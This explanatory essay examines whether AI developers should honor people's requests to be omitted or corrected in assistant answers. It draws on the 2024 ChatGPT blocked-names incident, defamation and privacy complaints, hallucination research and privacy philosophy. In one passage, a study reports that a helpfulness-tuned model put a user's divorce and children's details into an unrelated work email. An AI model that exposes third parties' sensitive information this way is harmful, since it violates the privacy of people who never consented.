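# Whether AI systems should honor people's wishes not to be discussed

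## How assistants come to talk about people, and what happens when someone objects

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot or agent built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. People ask assistants about other people, including politicians, job candidates, neighbors and exes. Some of those people object. They write to the developer, the company that trains or runs the assistant, and ask it to keep their name out of answers, leave out some fact about them, or stop repeating something false. Occasionally someone asks the assistant itself. The question is how far developers and their assistants should honor these wishes.

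### The blocked names of 2024

The question reached the news in late November 2024 because of what looked like a bug in ChatGPT. When users asked "Who is David Mayer?", it started to answer, stopped partway, erased what it had written and showed an error message, The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The chat then ended, and the user had to open a new one. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, whatever the topic, and so did an instruction to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Cuthbertson (2024) recounts in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that one user changed their account name to David Mayer and asked ChatGPT to recite the account information, which also failed.

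Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica found in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that all of them worked normally in the interface that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, sells to programmers. So the model could produce the names, but a name filter, a check outside the model, stopped any answer in which a listed name appeared.

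The error message was the same for all six, but the reasons (where anyone knows them) were not.

The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had stated that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, on the technology blog Techdirt, a reader of the blog noticed about a month after the threat that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name. The filter blocked his whole name, although he had complained about only one false story.

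Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had a similar grievance. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, said it arose from a trip that never happened, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He did not sue. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that OpenAI never contacted him and that he assumed the company would correct the error. Instead, it blocked ChatGPT from discussing him, and he wonders whether people need a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten.

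Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard Law School, had not complained, and early reports found no reason for his listing, so he asked OpenAI. By his account, which the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) reprints from The Atlantic, the company spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and put him on the list because the checker saw some fabrications.

Of the six, only Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, has publicized a request to OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing content from his personal information. He relied on European erasure law. Nobody outside the company seems to know why Faber, a CNBC anchor, was included, though Techdirt guesses that he also requested erasure.

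OpenAI said its tool had blocked the name "David Mayer" by mistake, but did not explain which David Mayer the block referred to, if any. Online speculation settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, who said he had not requested it. Another candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, and the historian's family described years of frozen payments and thwarted travel in The New York Times article *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). OpenAI would not say whether those troubles were connected to the block. By Tuesday, December 3, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still made it fail, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

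OpenAI said little publicly. It first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". A spokesman told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI gave Zittrain more detail, telling him that the list held a "tiny number" of names and that a name could be there because of a privacy request or because the model kept hallucinating (producing fluent falsehoods) about the person. It described the filter as a patch from early 2023 that it hoped to replace with something more refined. It would not discuss anyone's case but his. Legal threats alone do not explain the list, since ChatGPT wrote the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, when Ars Technica tested it.

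The incident is therefore odd evidence about honoring people's wishes. One man is on record as having asked for something like what he got. Another objected to a falsehood, and the company blocked his name as well. At least two others asked for nothing. A user who saw the error message could not tell whether the company had granted a request or hidden a defect instead of fixing it.

### How a person gets into an answer

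Ilse Varnholt, an invented person, is a retired surveyor who once served a term on a small town's council. A user asks an assistant, "What can you tell me about Ilse Varnholt?" The assistant can draw on what the model learned in training, pages it looks up, or what the user has supplied, and it often combines these sources.

With nothing else to go on, the assistant answers from training. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the training material includes publicly available internet text, data from partner companies, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide. OpenAI tries to keep out some of it, such as sites that mainly compile personal information. Nobody disputes that text scraped from the web contains personal data, but *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) explains that there is a legal dispute over whether the finished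 model does. A search engine keeps an index that points to outside pages, so its operator can delete an entry about Varnholt. The model has no such entry. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a language model holds information implicitly across its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with no direct links back to the source. The assistant therefore reconstructs what it writes about Varnholt, perhaps from a single set of council minutes, and might name the right council but wrongly describe her as an architect.

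An assistant that can search fetches pages while it answers, which is called retrieval. It might find a local paper's report of a planning quarrel, a gardening club's newsletter and an old property notice, and merge them into one paragraph. Each page was already public, but few people would have bothered to find all three. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies this aggregation of scattered public traces as a privacy risk. Training and retrieval can also use separate crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search function, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). A newspaper that blocks GPTBot may therefore still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

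The user may also bring Varnholt into the conversation. Her nephew, for example, might paste in a month of family emails about her hip operation, or the assistant might have notes from earlier chats in its memory. Such notes mention many people who never agreed to be in them. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which the stored memory includes the user's divorce and the names, ages and custody arrangements of two children. The task was to write an email asking a team lead for a different project. The ordinary version of GPT-4.1 wrote only about the request, but a version given extra training for helpfulness included sensitive personal details in the email.

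An assistant can also infer things that the user never typed. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) separately scored the facts that GPT-5.2 reported from conversations and the inferences it drew. Its inferences about family composition earned one of the top two scores only about 45% of the time. These inferences are partly about other people, so an answer can include a wrong guess about a relative.

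Suppose Varnholt now asks the developer to leave her alone. Even if the developer could remove her from the model, the assistant could still look up the planning quarrel. Keeping her out of search results would not affect what the assistant reads in emails. A filter on her name would cover all of this, but it would also stop her nephew from getting help with his own mail.

### Why obscurity brings false answers

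Varnholt runs a higher risk of a false answer than a president does, and the reason is mostly statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with Adam Kalai's own birthday. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for it three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama produced three different titles, also all wrong. (These were models available in May 2025, and none was searching the web.)

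Their explanation compares two tasks: writing true statements, and judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge. Look up the probability it assigns to a statement, and count the statement as valid if the probability is above a certain threshold. A model that makes a poor judge must then also be an unreliable writer, and the relationship is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

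Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements the model misjudges in a test where half are true and half are random falsehoods. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so if the training text never gave someone's date, the model can only guess. For such facts, err_iiv approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches one.

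From this they derive a rule of thumb that, before any further training, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, at least a fifth of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong. Varnholt's birthday appears once, if at all, while a president's appears thousands of times.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well are tuning them to guess. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that the rarer something is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make things up about it.

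Staufer tried to measure how much information models hold about real people. He took 200 people from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For each he checked whether a model ranked the true occupation, birthplace, citizenship, language or gender above 100 false alternatives, across eleven phrasings. In one mid-sized model, Llama 3.1-8B, the true value came first 38.8% of the time for the well-known group and 22.4% for the others. If a fact counted as known when any one phrasing brought it out, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%, so a single failed question is poor evidence that a model holds no information about someone.

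The real gap is probably wider than those figures, because even the "lesser-known" people in the study had Wikidata entries, which most people do not. But he tested openly available models of modest size, and an assistant that searches the web has less need to guess. Search helps Varnholt if she is worried about being called an architect, but it makes things worse if she was counting on nobody finding the planning quarrel.

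### What honoring a request can mean

Blocking a name is the crudest response available. Between that and ignoring the request there is a good deal of room:

| What the developer or assistant does | What the user learns about Varnholt |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks the name | Nothing, and nothing about any other Ilse Varnholt |
| Declines to discuss this person | Nothing about her, but namesakes (other people with her name) come through |
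| Withholds a kind of detail | Her career and council term, but not her address or her health |
| Omits or corrects one fact | Everything else, without the planning quarrel or with the error about her profession put right |
| Weighs the wish against other reasons | It depends: her council votes for a local historian, perhaps nothing for a stranger who wants to know when she is home |

OpenAI's stated policy falls mostly in the middle rows. *Consumer privacy* describes training models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses and contact details. *Privacy designed with intelligence* extends this to some data that is already public, and adds that users can ask OpenAI to remove "verifiable personal data" from what its models produce. A policy of declining by default can apply to everyone without anyone having to ask, so a person's request matters most where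 the model would otherwise have answered.

The user generally loses less further down the table, but the loss is harder to see. When ChatGPT crashed on a name, the failure was obvious. An answer about Varnholt that leaves out the planning quarrel seems complete, so a user deciding whether to hire her as a planning consultant would have no reason to look further.

If developers honored every request, an official convicted of bribery could have the conviction removed from an assistant's answers. If they used a name filter to do this, the assistant would also stop discussing other people with the same name. But refusing every request would have left in place the false claim that Hood had served a prison term, and it would not protect a woman whose violent former partner is asking an assistant where she lives now.

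## What a person may be asking for

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, wanted a correction, but ChatGPT stopped discussing him instead. Such mix-ups are easy to make because "please remove me" can express at least seven different wishes. Different wishes burden different people when granted.

| The person wants | Cost to the user | Cost to the public | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
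| No use of their name | Small, unless the user needs to know who it was | Harder to hold anyone responsible | Must also catch descriptions that identify the person |
| No description at all | Everything, harmless facts included | High if the person has power over others | Must tell the person apart from namesakes |
| One true fact left out | A gap the user cannot see | Often the fact that others most need | Must recognize the fact in any wording |
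| A false statement corrected | None | None, if the correction is true | Must find out what is true |
| Their own name or label used | Small for a name, larger for a flattering label | May lose the link to an earlier record | Must judge which labels are fair |
| No profile and no guesses | Loses inferences, many of them bad | Loses some investigative work | Must notice a profile that builds up over many questions |
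| No use in training | Almost none | Small, unless whole groups opt out | Must find one person in text that has no index |

### Names, facts and labels

A user may ask an assistant who was involved in an event or what a named person did. If a user asks which councilor was involved in the planning quarrel, the assistant can tell the story without naming Ilse Varnholt, and most users would lose little. But if the user has already typed her name, the facts are all the assistant can still withhold. Leaving out a name also fails when a role identifies someone. Suppose the only doctor on a small island gave a patient a fatal dose. Every resident knows who "the island's doctor" is, while "a doctor in the region" casts suspicion on all the region's other doctors.

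Asking for no description at all is a much bigger request. If a soil chemist has moved to another city to get away from a violent former partner, silence about her would help keep him from finding her, but it would also hide her research from colleagues. She might prefer that the assistant withhold only where she lives, but her university's name reveals the city, and that name appears on every paper she publishes.

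OpenAI does not promise to grant such requests. According to its removal form, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, the company weighs privacy against public interests such as access to information. During a three-year inquiry, OpenAI told four Canadian privacy regulators that it may refuse to remove information about public figures, whom it identifies by their presence on the internet, generally a Wikipedia page (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). It tends to refuse when the information is part of the person's public "persona", such as a subject they have been vocal about. The regulators could not get enough evidence to judge whether this process works. A Wikipedia page is a crude test, since the island doctor probably doesn't have one but matters more to his patients than a retired footballer who does.

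A request to leave out one true fact can deprive others of information they need, even if it seems modest. For example, a surgeon might have lost his license for a year because of drinking, got it back twelve years ago and had no trouble since. A patient choosing a surgeon would want to know that. The omission can also make the rest of the answer false. The assistant would be lying if it filled the gap by writing that he has practiced "continuously since 1998".

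According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI agreed to test a rule for withholding some personal details without anyone having to ask. Its models would refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's minor relatives, even if a current web page prints them.

Some people don't mind being discussed as long as the assistant uses their own terms. If a woman has changed her name, the new one is usually more useful to everybody. Such a request is harder to grant when a financial adviser changes his name after a regulator bars him and then starts selling investments again. If the assistant doesn't connect the two names, his next client will see no record of the ban. A developer that promises never to connect them may also have to keep a record of the connection in order to suppress it. Requests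 about labels are harder still, because people can choose their own names, but a politician who objects to "far-right" is disputing a description of positions that other people can check.

### Guesses and training data

A landlord gives an assistant the name of an applicant and asks whether she is likely to have children soon. The applicant would presumably want the assistant not to guess, and since GPT-5.2's guesses about families were often poor, the landlord would not lose much. A reporter might ask the same assistant to match a minister's relatives against company registers and work out who really owns a contractor. The assistant would be doing much the same thing in both cases, collecting scattered facts and inferring something that does not appear on any page. A flat rule against profiling would stop both, while a rule with an exception for reporters would require some way to tell who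 is a reporter.

A person may want a developer to keep their data out of training, before anyone asks the system a question. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes one such case, which Ireland's privacy regulator handled after a complaint in the Netherlands. In June 2023 the complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answers, they later objected to any training on their data, including what search engines show about them. OpenAI replied that its training text is not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, and had found no instance of theirs. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The regulator asked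 the complainant to say if they were not satisfied, received no reply and closed the case.

That promise may not achieve much, because people who write about someone online rarely include the person's email address, and a filter that looks for the address will miss most of what they write. If the filter did work, it could backfire, since a model is more likely to give false answers about people who rarely appear in its training data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI has since built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. People who never asked therefore now get part of what the complainant wanted.

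### Correction and silence

Nearly everyone gains from an accurate correction, but developers have difficulty finding out whether a correction is accurate. An actor who is registered as born in 1979, but has always told casting agents he was born in 1984, might sincerely resent the correct date and ask for the wrong one.

When a person asks for a correction, OpenAI requests links to the chats and enough detail to show the error, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. If it can verify that the information is about the person asking, it checks whether the model produces the statement and considers the circumstances, including whether the person is a public figure. It may then try to correct the model with further training. If that fails, it blocks the person's verified information, such as their name, from appearing in responses, even though the person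 asked for a correction and proved the error.

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer known for his long legal campaign against Meta, asked OpenAI to correct or erase his date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He did not want ChatGPT to stop discussing him altogether. In April 2024 noyb, the Vienna privacy group he founded, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reports that Schrems confirmed he was that figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused his request, saying it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. By noyb's account, OpenAI also argued that a total block would infringe its freedom to inform the public.

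OpenAI was right to object to a total block. Schrems's cases affect how American companies may handle Europeans' data, and people have good reason to ask about them. But he had not asked OpenAI to stop discussing his cases. Since a wrong birthday doesn't inform anyone, OpenAI's argument is a reason to leave the false date in place only if no narrower remedy exists.

As a smaller remedy, noyb thought ChatGPT should have told users that it did not have Schrems's date of birth. He had asked for correction or erasure, so leaving out that one detail should have been enough for him. OpenAI had some reason to call this difficult, because a filter that catches the date could still miss his age or star sign. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners later accepted that it may be almost impossible for OpenAI to guarantee that a proven error never comes back.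 But a fix that worked most of the time would have been better than none.

noyb also made a broader argument, which I-don't-know answers alone would not satisfy. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that companies cannot use a system to generate data about individuals if its results are not accurate and transparent. Read strictly, that would silence assistants about everyone. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, without web search, its models' accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70%. The later GPT-5 Thinking did far better when asked for biographies of notable people, with hallucination rates of 3.7% without the web and 1.0% with it, but even 1% is not zero. ChatGPT would have to stop writing about Schrems's lawsuits too, which is the result that OpenAI warned of. A duty to admit ignorance and to fix errors that people report is much easier to defend.

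OpenAI's 2024 answer is now out of date. The company has told Canadian regulators that it can block a single detail about a public figure while letting accurate details through. After a correction request, it can also prompt the model to search the web when users ask about that person, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. So OpenAI could probably now give Schrems what he asked for. But it described blocking single details as a tool for public figures, and a web search does little for a private person if the web has no reliable information about them.

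The public record shows no ruling on his complaint. The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. An Irish complaint-handling unit has had the case since January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed it as pending in late 2025.

noyb's other complaint concerns a man with no public role. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for it. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT had his hometown right, and the number and sex of his children. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply, according to noyb (2025), which filed the complaint with the Norwegian regulator that March.

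Holmen wants both correction and silence. His complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model to produce accurate results about him, and restrict its use of his data during the investigation. An accurate answer about Schrems would describe a long public career, but the accurate parts of the answer about Holmen were his town and his three sons, which a stranger has no obvious need to know. At the time, ChatGPT's best possible answer was probably that it had no reliable information about him. Today an accurate answer might well mention the complaint, which would link his name to the murder story again.

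noyb does not accept silence as a final remedy, however. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* quotes its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli, who objects to companies that "hide" false information from users while they still process it internally. It is not clear that OpenAI has anything to hide in this case. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing to connect Holmen's name with a murder, so ChatGPT may have made up the story on the spot. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether an invented statement is personal data at all. The article's answer is that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and this one, with its full name, real town and prison sentence, reads as fact.

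The public evidence is limited. noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole chat, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory was off and that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but it has not shared evidence of this, and The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other assistants. The answer was false either way, but if the earlier conversation steered ChatGPT toward the story, retraining the model on one question might not fix much. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the story has stopped appearing, which noyb attributes to ChatGPT's web search. Holmen and noyb still worry that the model retains it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

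noyb had aimed the complaint at OpenAI's American company in the hope of keeping it in Norway. It went to Ireland all the same, where the Data Protection Commission was handling it in October 2026, Jansen reports. In November noyb still listed it as pending.

Some false accusations arise from a person's real work. Microsoft's Copilot presented a court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. Blocking his name would have removed the accusation, but also any mention of his journalism.

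### Five test cases

The following cases are invented, and in each of them somebody has a good reason to object to the easy answer.

A regional transport minister is under investigation for steering contracts to her brother's firm, but prosecutors have not charged her. She asks developers to leave the investigation out of answers until it ends, because people read "under investigation" as "guilty". She also wants them to correct an assistant's statement that she faces charges. Correcting the statement would harm nobody, but omitting the investigation would keep voters from learning about it before an election.

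An electrician burgled two houses when he was 20. He is now 43 and has not been in trouble since. Enough time has passed that the law in his country treats the conviction as spent, so he no longer has to disclose it for most purposes. The local paper's report is still online. He wants AI assistants to leave the burglaries out when someone asks about him, and most of the people who ask are customers about to let him into their homes.

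A stranger abducted a fifteen-year-old girl, and newspapers printed her name for weeks while the police searched for her. Now in her thirties, she accepts that people will discuss the crime, but she wants AI assistants to stop supplying her name. However, people know the case by her name, and a documentary has it in the title.

A nurse writes a popular blog about failings in hospitals under a pen name. She is happy for assistants to discuss the blog, but she doesn't want them to connect it with her legal name or try to work out who she is from her style and the details she lets slip. If an assistant declines to answer only when a user guesses correctly, it gives her away, so it has to decline for wrong guesses too. Her managers would like to know who she is, and so would a patient who recognized himself in a post and thinks she got his case wrong.

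A woman asked a developer to keep her out of answers, and the developer filtered out her name. Now the assistant can't tell galleries about a sculptor with the same name, who made no such request and wants people to find her. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, OpenAI says it considers shared names case by case and will not correct or block information it cannot tie to the person asking. This gives the sculptor some protection if her name is common, but it may also make it harder for people with common names to get false statements removed.

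## Whether people have a moral claim over what is said about them

The minister, the electrician and the others would probably all be happier if people did as they ask, but that doesn't show that anyone owes it to them. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether you wrong someone by talking about them against their wishes, mostly with newspapers, neighbors and former lovers in mind.

### Reason, burden and veto

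Suppose Ilse Varnholt, the retired surveyor, asks a neighbor to stop telling people about the planning quarrel. How strongly does that bind the neighbor?

Varnholt's wish might be a *reason* for the neighbor to keep quiet, which she should weigh against the reasons to speak, including her dinner guests' enjoyment of the story. Or it might shift the *burden* of justification, so that the neighbor should keep quiet unless she has a good enough purpose. Amusing her guests wouldn't be enough, and if in doubt she should say nothing. Or it might be a *veto*, in which case she must keep quiet even when a friend is about to hire Varnholt as a planning consultant and asks what Varnholt was like to deal with.

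According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have long disputed whether privacy deserves protection as an interest, a moral right or a legal right. People also confuse these in everyday arguments. They might conclude that the neighbor must obey Varnholt's wish because it counts for something, or that it counts for nothing because the neighbor needn't obey it. Both are mistakes, because a wish can count for something without being binding.

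### Control over information about oneself

The most familiar argument treats privacy as control over information about oneself. Its classic source is *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) by Alan Westin, an American scholar of public law. A law journal article, *The Right to Privacy: A Sceptical View* (1975), paraphrases his definition as saying that people, groups and institutions have a right to decide how much others learn about them and in what way. Most philosophers who think privacy is a right of its own may understand it as control, according to *The right to privacy unveiled*, a survey of the theories.

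The definition can be turned into an argument that people have a veto over whether others pass on information about them. People have a strong interest in deciding who knows what about them, because their relationships depend on it (a patient tells her doctor things she wouldn't tell her boss). Anyone who passes on information about a person makes that decision for them, which nobody may do without the person's agreement. So if the person says no, others must keep quiet.

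Hardly anyone denies that people have an interest in what is said about them, but how far that interest extends is not obvious. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a person's right to determine how far "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" reach others, a passage Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. A person starts with control over her thoughts and feelings because others mostly don't know them until she shares them. But Westin's definition covers all information about her, and other people learned most of that by being there. If forty people watched the planning quarrel, Varnholt never decided what they knew, so the neighbor who describes it is not taking a decision away from her.

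A defender can answer that Varnholt had some control, since she knew roughly who was in the hall. In *Balancing Privacy and Free Speech*, Tunick (2015) defends a legitimate interest in limiting how far information about us spreads. That seems right, but an interest in limiting the story's spread doesn't give Varnholt a way to silence the forty.

The definition also covers institutions, which ought to worry anyone who sympathizes with the blogging nurse, because her hospital could claim that it, too, is entitled to determine what people learn about it. Institutions can be dropped from the definition because they have no friendships to protect, but individuals also hide things that others need to know. *A Sceptical View* responds to the older slogan that privacy is a right "to be let alone" by asking what the person wants to be let alone to do, and suggests cheating the tax authorities or poisoning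 customers. A defender of control will then say that people may control only what others have no good reason to know. But then each case depends on the quality of other people's reasons rather than on what the person wants.

A person's claim that nobody else may decide what is said about her is harder to defend when the facts also concern someone else. The writer Joyce Maynard described living with J. D. Salinger in her memoir *At Home in the World*. Lever (2011), in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*, points out that the book plainly reduced Salinger's privacy, but that nobody has property rights in a shared history as a couple. The same problem arises with control. On Westin's definition, Maynard and Salinger may each determine how information about themselves reaches others, and the months they lived together are part of both their lives. If each had a veto, either could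 keep those months private, and Maynard would lose control of her own story. The interest in control therefore gives each person a reason for or against disclosure, but it cannot support a veto over events they shared.

The argument is stronger for the letters Salinger wrote to Maynard. Lever reports that Salinger couldn't stop her from selling them, but that a court agreed nobody should publish their contents without his permission. Maynard could describe living with him from memory, but the letters were his own words, addressed to one reader, and publishing them would have taken from him a decision that was his to make.

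### The norms of the setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, proposed that information about people should be shared only as the norms of its setting allow. She thinks control over information is the wrong starting point. In an example from Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), medical norms let a physician share a patient's symptoms and family history, but not the patient's name, with colleagues to help with a diagnosis.

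Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that there is nothing wrong with the flow of information about people in itself, since social life depends on it. Judging a particular flow requires identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent." If the flow breaks a norm that people in that setting already follow, there is a presumption against it. Someone can overcome this presumption by showing that the new flow better serves the people it affects, wider values such as free speech and fairness, and the purposes of the setting.

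This is an argument for shifting the burden when a disclosure would break an existing norm, whether or not the person objects to it. A priest who repeats a confession breaks a norm even if the penitent never asked him to keep quiet. Constituents expect to know how their representative voted, and the representative can't change that by objecting. Nissenbaum explicitly rejects the idea that the subject's control is the only test. On her theory, a person who asks others to follow an existing norm has a strong claim, but would have it even without asking. A person who asks for an exception to the norm needs another argument.

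Critics complain that the theory doesn't give definite answers. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), cites three of them and adds a practical worry that if courts adopted the theory, its vagueness would favor companies, which can afford to argue about norms in case after case. The same difficulty arises outside court. When the neighbor tells the prospective client about the planning quarrel, she could be discussing local politics, where a councilor's conduct is open to anyone, chatting casually, or giving a job reference, where people expect her to be fair and to keep to what matters for the job. The choice of comparison largely determines the answer, and the person who wants to talk will usually be the one who makes it.

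Nissenbaum can reply that her questions at least show what has changed. Putting court records online, for example, lets anyone with an internet connection read files that once reached only the few people who travelled to the courthouse. People often defend this by saying that "public is public", but that overlooks the larger audience. Nissenbaum's reply is a good one, though it shows only that the change needs a justification, not whether the justification succeeds.

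The other weak point is the presumption in favor of existing norms. Nissenbaum defends it because these norms reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but concedes that critical theorists may call this naive, since powerful people have a large influence on what gets settled. Many families have a firm norm against telling outsiders what goes on at home. A daughter who writes a memoir about her father's violence breaks it. Nissenbaum's theory would surely let her publish, because the norm protects the father and harms the rest of the family. But it seems wrong that she should start out owing him a justification. One could say that memoir is a separate setting, with norms that favor the writer. That would remove the presumption against her, but it also shows how much the theory's answer depends on which setting one chooses.

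### Control over how one presents oneself

Marmor (2015), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, keeps the idea of control but narrows it to how people present themselves to others. People have an interest in a reasonable measure of this control, and they can exercise it only if they can roughly predict who will learn what from their actions. Marmor therefore argues that you violate someone's right to privacy when you manipulate their environment, without adequate justification, in a way that significantly reduces their control.

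A woman who sings at a friend's party expects the guests to hear her. If one of them secretly streams the song to her colleagues, she has shown them something without choosing to. The same wrong can occur without secrecy. Marmor imagines a government that announces it will record every phone call from now on. Everyone knows about the recording, but they have too few ways to talk to a distant friend without the government hearing too.

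One might object that an interest in presenting oneself is partly an interest in fooling people. A financial adviser who changes his name after a regulator bars him is also managing how he presents himself. Marmor would have to answer that the adviser's interest in hiding the ban is not reasonable. That is plausible, but the answer depends mostly on what counts as reasonable, and people disagree about that. Marmor accepts this, and on his account the right is "narrower in scope, and fuzzier in its boundaries" than people commonly think.

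It is also narrower than most people who ask for silence would like, because ordinary talk doesn't manipulate anything. Varnholt quarreled at an open meeting in a small town and could have predicted that people would discuss it, so Marmor's argument gives her very little basis for a complaint against the neighbor.

The nurse has a stronger claim, because a pen name is a well-understood way of showing one's opinions to readers without showing them to one's managers. Someone who identifies her by comparing the style of her posts with her staff newsletter articles has made the posts reveal something she had good reason to think they didn't. By Marmor's standard, that person needs an adequate justification. The patient who thinks she misdescribed his case might have one, but curiosity wouldn't be enough.

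Marmor separates privacy from the fear that someone will misuse information. People guard their credit card numbers only because a thief could spend their money, and they hide a cancer diagnosis from an employer largely because the employer might not promote them. Many requests not to be discussed come from this kind of fear. For example, the soil chemist is hiding from her violent former partner. Telling him which city she lives in would help him find her, which would be wrong even if nobody had a right to privacy.

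Marmor also rejects the picture of privacy as a dome that hides whatever happens beneath it. If it is wrong to yell at your daughter in public, it is also wrong at home. Marmor's view handles the case of the violent father better than Nissenbaum's presumption does, because if there is no protected zone, the father can't complain that the memoir broke into one.

### The chance to change

The electrician who burgled two houses at 20 has a different argument, which applies no matter who first knew about the burglaries or how they found out. People can change so much that an old act is no longer a good guide to what they will do, but others who hear about it tend to give it too much weight. Changing also depends partly on other people, since he can't become a trusted tradesman if nobody will trust him. So people who know about the burglaries should generally not bring them up.

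An American court once accepted something close to such a claim. A man had sued Reader's Digest for naming him, eleven years after his conviction, in connection with an armed robbery that involved a gun battle with the police. As Volokh (2000) recounts in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, the court thought that the man's neighbors should ideally recognize his present worth and forget his past. It also thought that people are not that forgiving, so it sided with his effort to keep his past to himself.

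Volokh, an American law professor, disagrees with nearly all of this. He argues that criminals can change but often don't, and that no court can know a man has behaved well for eleven years, only that nobody has caught him. The man's neighbors are entitled to decide for themselves how much an old robbery matters, and they may care more about whom to trust with their children than about whom to vote for. Volokh also borrows the legal scholar Richard Epstein's point that the man's concealment might count against him, because for eleven years he has denied people the chance to judge him on the whole truth.

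Epstein's point is too broad. Nobody tells new neighbors the worst things he has done, and we don't call everyone a deceiver. Silence is deceptive when the other person has good reason to expect to be told, as a business partner might about a past fraud. How well an old crime predicts a new one is a factual question, and the answer will differ between a burglary at 20 and a fraud at 45. If listeners do overreact, one could tell them more by mentioning the 23 honest years along with the burglaries. That would be fairer, but it may not help the former burglar much if listeners remember only the burglaries.

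A burglar's victims have a story too, and they may tell it for as long as they like, but they can usually tell it without naming him.

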